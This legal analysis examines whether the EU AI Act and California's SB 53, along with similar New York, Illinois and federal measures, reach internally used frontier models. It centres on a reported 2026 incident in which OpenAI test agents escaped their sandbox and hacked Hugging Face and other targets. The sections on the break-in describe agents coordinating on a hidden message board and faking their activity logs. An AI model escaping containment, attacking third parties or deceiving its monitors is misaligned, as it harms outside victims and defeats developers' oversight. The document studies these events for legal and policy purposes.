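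Companies often use their models internally for a while before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its release, and Anthropic has used versions of its Claude models in its own work before launch. In *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, Pistillo (2025) treats it as an open question whether the Act covers models at this stage and works through the arguments on both sides.

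The case against covering models used only internally starts with the Act's duties, which attach to placing a model on the EU market. That means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity, and a company that keeps a model to itself doesn't supply it to anyone. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also excludes models in development, so they can't be general-purpose models with systemic risk. Legislators who wanted to regulate internal use could have written it into the articles, as California did in its law on frontier models.

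Several other parts of the text support the case for coverage. A company whose lawyers and recruiters also use the model can't meet the "sole purpose" requirement. The definition excludes models used "before" they go on the market, which is an odd way to describe a model its owner never intends to sell. Under Recital 97, the duties shouldn't apply to models used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to serving customers and don't affect people's rights, but models with systemic risk should always be covered.

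In its guidelines, the Commission considers a model placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are "essential for providing a product or service" to others, or that affect the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens a company's European job applicants would be covered. But the Commission doesn't explain "essential". If a model writes most of the code for a chatbot sold in Europe, the model's owner could argue that engineers would otherwise have written the code more slowly, and a regulator could argue that the chatbot depends on the model.

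The Act can also cover a model because of the AI system that contains it. The Act counts a system as put into service when a company supplies it for its own use in the EU, and under Recital 97 a provider's own model inside such a system counts as placed on the market. An internal coding assistant used by engineers in Dublin or Paris would fit these rules quite well. The argument for coverage is much weaker if only engineers in California use it.

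The Act probably covers a powerful model that does a company's everyday work in Europe. The research exemptions are strongest for a model that a company uses outside the EU and only to develop other models. But many safety researchers worry most about this use, because models that help build their successors could speed up progress beyond what people can oversee.

### A model that escapes a test

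The research exemptions came under pressure after OpenAI agents broke out of a test in July 2026 and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. In October, a Commission official explained the Commission's position to Euronews (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). "We won't enforce in the testing phase", the official said, but the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act clearly doesn't apply to development and testing, and that it is "a bit of a stretch" to say a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes.

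The Commission's argument resembles the Court of Justice's reasoning in *Ryneš*, where a home camera lost its exemption because it also filmed the street. The argument is weaker here because the household exemption depended on the nature of the activity, whereas "placing on the market" describes something a company does, and OpenAI didn't supply the escaped agents to anybody. Article 2(8) doesn't exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system outside the laboratory, and an accident doesn't fit that definition well.

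In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, pointed to the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets a manufacturer argue that a product left its control against its will. Gori questioned whether an AI company should be able to rely on not having wanted an incident, or whether regulators should look at what it did to prevent one. The directive supports Scannell's reading of the words, but Gori's question is a reason for lawmakers to change them.

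The Commission's own guidelines give it a better argument, because they treat everything from the start of the large pre-training run as one lifecycle. The Commission also told Soares that the duty to manage systemic risk applies throughout that lifecycle, until the model is retired. The duty to notify before training ends also shows that the Act can apply before a model is on sale. So if a company later sells the model that escaped, or was already selling it, the Commission has authority over the company's safety practices during testing.

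This argument fails if the company scraps the model and never sells it. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, made the related point that a provider facing a recall can say it has shut down one model and is using another.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission, acting through the AI Office, has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a provider to reduce risks. In extreme cases it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) puts the maximum at more than €9 billion for a company like Alphabet. The Commission can also fine providers that give misleading answers or refuse access.

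Wilson Sonsini notes that providers generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models they placed on the market before 2 August 2025. The Commission takes a broad view of a model's lifecycle, and if later versions from the same pre-training run count as the same model, a company could argue that they get the same extra time.

The AI Office prefers to talk to providers before taking formal steps. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls the Office's private "technical compliance dialogues" with providers a "first tool of choice", and says that in one important way nothing would change in August. On 24 August, however, the Office sent its first formal requests for information, titled "Simple request for information". Mätzler, who represents providers and had found the Office very cooperative until then, reports in *Takeaways for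 GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that more than 30 providers received the requests. One set of questions covered safety and security, and the other covered copyright and transparency. The requests went mainly to companies that were not already in informal contact with the Office.

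The Commission's tone changed in September, after more incidents involving AI agents became public. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for the providers "to get their house in order", and mentioned recalls. A few days later, a spokesperson said the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares also reports that the Commission acknowledged that a report from OpenAI was missing. It concerned an accident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and reached RubyGems, a site that distributes software.

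By mid-October the AI Office had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their summer incidents because it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. It later asked further questions, which according to Uuk covered how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected, what the companies had changed and whether new models were becoming harder to monitor. The steps reported by late November were all requests for information, not findings that a company had broken the Act.

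That is quick compared with the Irish inquiry into Facebook's ads, but the Office is small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit, or about one for each provider that received a request in August. Christoph cites the think tank Pour Demain, which recommended at least 160 staff by 2030. The shortage matters for the thresholds too, because the Office relies mainly on providers to report how much computing their models took. In November, Pour Demain and other groups urged the EU to build the capacity to check these figures.

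### Will the code of practice settle the meanings first?

Providers can show that they comply by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and which covers transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the signatories, but Meta refused to sign. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Office promised that during the Code's first year it would treat signatories who hadn't yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Signatories can also expect fewer information requests than companies that don't sign.

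The code will probably settle many questions about how to comply. It spells out what an adequate risk assessment contains, which the Act does not, and companies that follow it have little reason to ask a court for a different answer. For several years it could set the working standard, as FTC consent orders did in American privacy law, except that outsiders can read the whole standard in one place before anyone is accused.

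The code mostly assumes that a company is covered. Who is covered depends on the guidelines, which the Commission can revise at any time. The 10²³ criterion and the one-third rule may become settled in practice without a court ruling, because they are easy to apply and few companies gain much by challenging them. A company just above a threshold has more to gain, but it can usually argue within the Commission's own framework that its case is unusual.

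Internal use is a harder case. The code comes close to addressing it by listing the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. A signatory might accept oversight of its internal models without conceding that the Act requires it. That would give the Commission most of what it wants but leave the legal question open, and the signatory could change its mind once compliance became expensive.

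If a provider offers to address a systemic risk, Article 93 also lets the Commission make the offer binding and close the case. The drawback, as with a consent order, is that a provider that has settled has no reason to challenge the Commission's reading of the law in court.

The question will reach a court only if the Commission fines a company or issues an order against it, and the company challenges that decision. It could do so directly in the EU's General Court. Meta is a plausible candidate because it has not signed the code of practice and is already challenging the Commission's decision on its ads.

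## How did California's frontier AI law fare in its first major incident?

The EU's duties for general-purpose models start when a company places a model on the market, so it is uncertain how far they reach models that stay inside the company. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) explicitly covers the development, storage and use of the most powerful models as well as their release. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. That July, agents running partly on an unreleased OpenAI model attacked another company, and a state official concluded that OpenAI had no duty to report the attack.

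### Who has duties under SB 53

*California SB 53* (2025), the copy of the statute in AGORA's archive of AI laws, defines a foundation model as one that is trained on broad data and can do many kinds of task. A foundation model is a frontier model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk. Later training counts toward the total, so a model that took 9 × 10²⁵ operations at first and another 2 × 10²⁵ in fine-tuning is a frontier model, at 1.1 × 10²⁶.

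A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, such a model and has used or intends to use that much computing on it. Because the definition depends on what "the person has used", it probably leaves out a company that downloads another company's frontier model and adapts it with little additional computing. SB 53 has no equivalent of the European Commission's one-third rule for such companies.

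The law defines a large frontier developer as one whose gross revenue, including its affiliates', exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Only these companies must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and send the state regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Every frontier developer must report serious incidents, but only large ones face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. A laboratory with billions in investment but little revenue would therefore have to report serious incidents but face no fine for failing to do so.

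These thresholds are rules in Kaplow's sense, and OpenAI is plainly above both. The definition of "catastrophic risk" leaves more to argue about. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. (An earlier draft had set the line at more than 100 deaths, according to a California State Assembly analysis.) The model must also do one of three things:

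- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Frontier developers have 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The statute recognises four kinds:

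1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights (its parameters), or changes or copies them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Harm results from a catastrophic risk that has materialised.
3. The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

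### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped their closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI announced that its agents were responsible.

No reports suggest that anybody was injured, which rules out the categories for stolen weights and loss of control, although OpenAI had clearly lost control. The agents did two of the three things on the statute's list for catastrophic harm, since they carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded their developer. But on an ordinary reading, a risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage materialises only when harm on that scale occurs, and *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) describes the monetary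 harm as limited.

That leaves deception, which has three parts. Arnold and Llerena, who published their analysis within weeks of the attack, thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI but noted that public reporting didn't show whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. In late August, OpenAI let two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigate. They found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a hidden message board and that some 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Agents had also faked parts of their own activity logs, which almost certainly counts as a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring.

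KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes SB 53 to exclude the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exclusion more narrowly, and their reading fits the statute's words better. The exclusion covers evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior," which means deceiving the developer, but OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking on a set task. The exclusion also appears only in the deception category, so an evaluation that injured somebody could still be reportable.

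The last part, "materially increased catastrophic risk", is the hardest to satisfy. Arnold and Llerena point out that nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the potential harm, and that this attack fell far short of mass injury. The statute doesn't specify what the increase should be measured against. A regulator could argue that hundreds of agents attacking an outside company, unnoticed by their developer, showed a greater danger than anyone had documented. OpenAI could answer that the attack revealed an existing danger without increasing it.

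### The state's answer

At an Assembly hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. METR's findings about the logs were not yet public. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law isn't meant to make AI companies report every security incident. This is true, but it doesn't explain which part of the deception category the hack didn't meet.

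The office's view doesn't bind courts, and a judge might disagree with it. The Act instructs courts to construe it liberally "to effectuate its purposes", one of which is to inform public authorities of emerging risks. The EU does nearly the reverse by reading exemptions strictly, but both approaches push towards more duties. The state's best argument is the bill's history. The California State Assembly's analysis called SB 53 "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

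Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, believes SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. He has an interest in thinking so, but the bill's text gives his view some support. It would have counted autonomous behavior that a user hadn't requested as a safety incident if the behavior demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even without deception or injury. Whether the break-in increased that risk would still have been disputed.

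Arnold and Llerena mainly criticize the law for making a company judge whether its model was deceptive and whether the risk has grown before it knows if it must report an incident, although the report is meant to help others make those judgments. Even a report would have revealed little, because it needs only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved internal use. It is also exempt from the state's public records law.

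SB 53's procedure for updating its definitions doesn't cover "critical safety incident". By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The legislature didn't authorise the Office of Emergency Services to redefine "critical safety incident" either.

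### California sued under older and broader laws

On 4 August, several state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI to preserve its records, citing possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. California Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation and then served a subpoena (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, 2 October). He sued OpenAI on 16 November in state court in San Francisco (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026).

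The caption of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* lists the unfair competition law and section 3494 of the Civil Code, which concerns public nuisance. Neither the caption nor Bonta's opening paragraphs mention SB 53, but it could still be part of the case because of how the unfair competition law works.

That law prohibits any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business act or practice", and each adjective is a separate ground. An "unlawful" practice is one that breaks some other law, so the case could include a violation of SB 53 even if the caption doesn't mention it. A "fraudulent" practice is one likely to deceive the public, even if the company didn't intend to. "Unfair" can cover conduct that no other law forbids, much as it does for the FTC. The state can seek up to $2,500 per violation. If a court counted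 each of 100,000 misled customers as a violation, the maximum would be $250 million, far above SB 53's $1 million. Judges have discretion over both the count and the amount.

A public nuisance is, roughly, something that unreasonably interferes with the health, comfort or property of a considerable number of people at once. Factory smoke is the traditional example, and California courts have also applied the doctrine to companies that promoted lead paint for use in homes. The usual remedy is abatement, which requires the defendant to stop or clean up the problem.

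Bonta alleges that:

- OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, in an environment it should have known was flawed;
- it assured the public that such tests were under strict control and constant oversight, while it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped;
- its agents also attacked other targets, including foreign government databases with health information and OpenAI's own systems;
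- it admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing;
- it obstructed his investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted documents.

No court has ruled on any of this. OpenAI has confirmed that its agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face, and the independent investigators confirmed how many agents took part. But Mission Local reports that the investigators had agreed not to examine whether OpenAI's safeguards were effective or how well the company had responded. So their findings neither support nor refute Bonta's central claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

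OpenAI's public account in July suggests how it might contest that claim. The company said that it had confined its models to an isolated environment, that they got out through a previously unknown flaw, and that it needed better monitoring during internal tests. Bonta counters that OpenAI knew its models were unpredictable, had switched off their usual protections and had already missed earlier escapes.

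OpenAI could also argue that the legislature had decided which incidents matter and left this one out. In *Cel-Tech* (1999), the California Supreme Court held that nobody can use the unfair competition law to attack conduct that the legislature has permitted. But the court distinguished permitting conduct from merely not prohibiting it, and SB 53 explicitly makes its duties cumulative with those under other laws and doesn't "limit any rights or remedies under existing law". An incident below the reporting threshold is therefore exempt only from the reporting requirement.

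The older laws have weaknesses too. Hugging Face was one victim, and the attack had ended months before the lawsuit, so the nuisance claim rests heavily on the danger that further escapes pose to everyone who uses a connected computer. A court that finds a nuisance will also have to write an order that OpenAI can follow. If the order requires only "reasonable" safeguards, OpenAI could object that it is too vague to enforce, as LabMD did when it defeated the FTC. The claim about misleading statements looks the most straightforward, because a judge can compare what OpenAI promised with what it did.

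Suing for deception may also be easier under the older unfair competition law than under SB 53. SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, an exemption the older law lacks. Florida's Attorney General has likewise relied on general law, citing the state's deceptive trade practices act in a separate suit against OpenAI.

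### A company's own framework as the law

SB 53 offered Bonta another route that doesn't depend on the definition of an incident. A large developer that fails to follow its own published framework can owe a penalty even if nothing went wrong, and the framework must cover models that get around oversight during internal use. Bonta alleges that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If those policies are in its published framework, the same conduct could violate SB 53.

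A watchdog group, the Midas Project, had made a claim of this type in February, accusing OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that it was complying with the law, according to Fortune (2026). The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Only the attorney general can sue for SB 53's penalties, so the Midas Project couldn't take the question to court itself.

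The duty is unusual because the company writes the framework that binds it. A vague framework is harder to violate than a precise one, so the law gives companies some reason to keep theirs vague.

On 21 August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. The company had opposed SB 1047 and hadn't supported SB 53 until Newsom signed it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (2026). It wanted developers to monitor models for serious incidents during training or evaluation, and defined such incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise that party's confidential information.

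OpenAI's proposed definition would cover the Hugging Face incident, and the word "could" might even extend it to failed attempts. But extending SB 53 to training would not have been enough by itself, because the law already covers internal use and the incident lacked the required injury or proof of increased catastrophic risk. Limiting the definition to incidents affecting third parties would also exclude an attack on OpenAI's own systems, which some safety researchers would consider at least as worrying. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI mocked parts of OpenAI's post but welcomed the proposal, because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

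The legislative session was then nearly over. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, still listed getting the government enough information about serious incidents among the tasks ahead of California.

### New York and Illinois use the same words

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 also regulate frontier models. According to Arnold and Llerena, both define "critical safety incident" exactly as California does, so the same argument about Hugging Face would apply in all three states.

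The laws' definitions of covered models have converged too. Maldonado, in *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, explains that New York originally combined a similar computing threshold with a minimum training cost of $100 million and also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to imitate a larger one. Amendments in March 2026 replaced both provisions with California's language, which Illinois's law matches. A distilled model can inherit much of the original's ability with far less computing, so New York's first version would have closed a gap that all three laws now share.

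The laws differ more in their procedures. New York's law, as Governor Kathy Hochul described it when she signed it, requires a report within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and gives oversight to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services. The Next Web reports that OpenAI backed the New York and Illinois laws, which have stronger requirements than California's.

Maldonado objects that the 10²⁶ threshold has no strong technical basis. The Biden administration chose it in 2023, before any model on the market had reached it. The research group Epoch AI expects about 30 notable models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed number is easy to apply, but it will cover more and more companies unless legislators change it. These states also have no equivalent of the EU's procedure for letting a provider argue that its model is less advanced than the leading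 ones.

The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, is more favourable. Its *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The July incident is a fair test of that view, with mixed results. The public learned about the attack from the two companies, not through mandatory reporting, but a published framework does give an attorney general something to enforce.

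Identical wording should make a first ruling more influential. A California decision on what "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk" wouldn't bind judges in New York or Illinois, but they could adopt its reasoning, as other courts did with *Zeran*.

### What Washington might change

A valid federal law could override, or pre-empt, all three state laws. SB 53 includes a provision that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

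On 11 December 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the ones it considered too onerous. It also told the FCC to consider a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would pre-empt conflicting state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state statute, so the administration needs a court, an agency with the necessary authority, or Congress to override state AI laws. The FCC's authority is doubtful because courts have ruled that it can't displace state net neutrality laws in an area it has no power to regulate.

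OpenAI has its own plan for pre-emption, which it calls "reverse federalism". Under the 2 June version, Congress would turn the California, New York and Illinois laws into federal law and then pre-empt the states (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026). This could extend the current definition of an incident, including its gaps, to the whole country unless Congress rewrote it. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft from the same week, used the same 10²⁶ threshold, according to Maldonado.

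By 4 December 2026 members of Congress had put forward three major AI proposals, none of which had become law. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared them that month in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California could keep SB 53 and add to it.

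| Proposal | What it would do | What that leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | Sets no binding federal safety standards | What counts as safe enough, apart from models the government blocks |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Requires approval before release of an advanced model | Much of the standard, until the regulator decides on particular models |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Puts government evaluators inside companies, and makes developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | Which actions were unintended, which courts would probably decide |

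The SAFE AI Act fits the July incident best. Hugging Face was a third party and OpenAI hadn't told its agents to attack it, so the Act wouldn't require proof of deception or a billion dollars in damage. Requiring approval before release wouldn't by itself have stopped a test of an unreleased model. The Act would also let the government require limits on how fast models' capabilities grow, but most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

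The new regulator's power over these meanings would depend on small differences in drafting. If Congress only lets the regulator block "dangerous" models, then under *Loper Bright* a company could ask a court to decide what "dangerous" means. A clause telling the regulator to define the word would leave most of that decision to the regulator.
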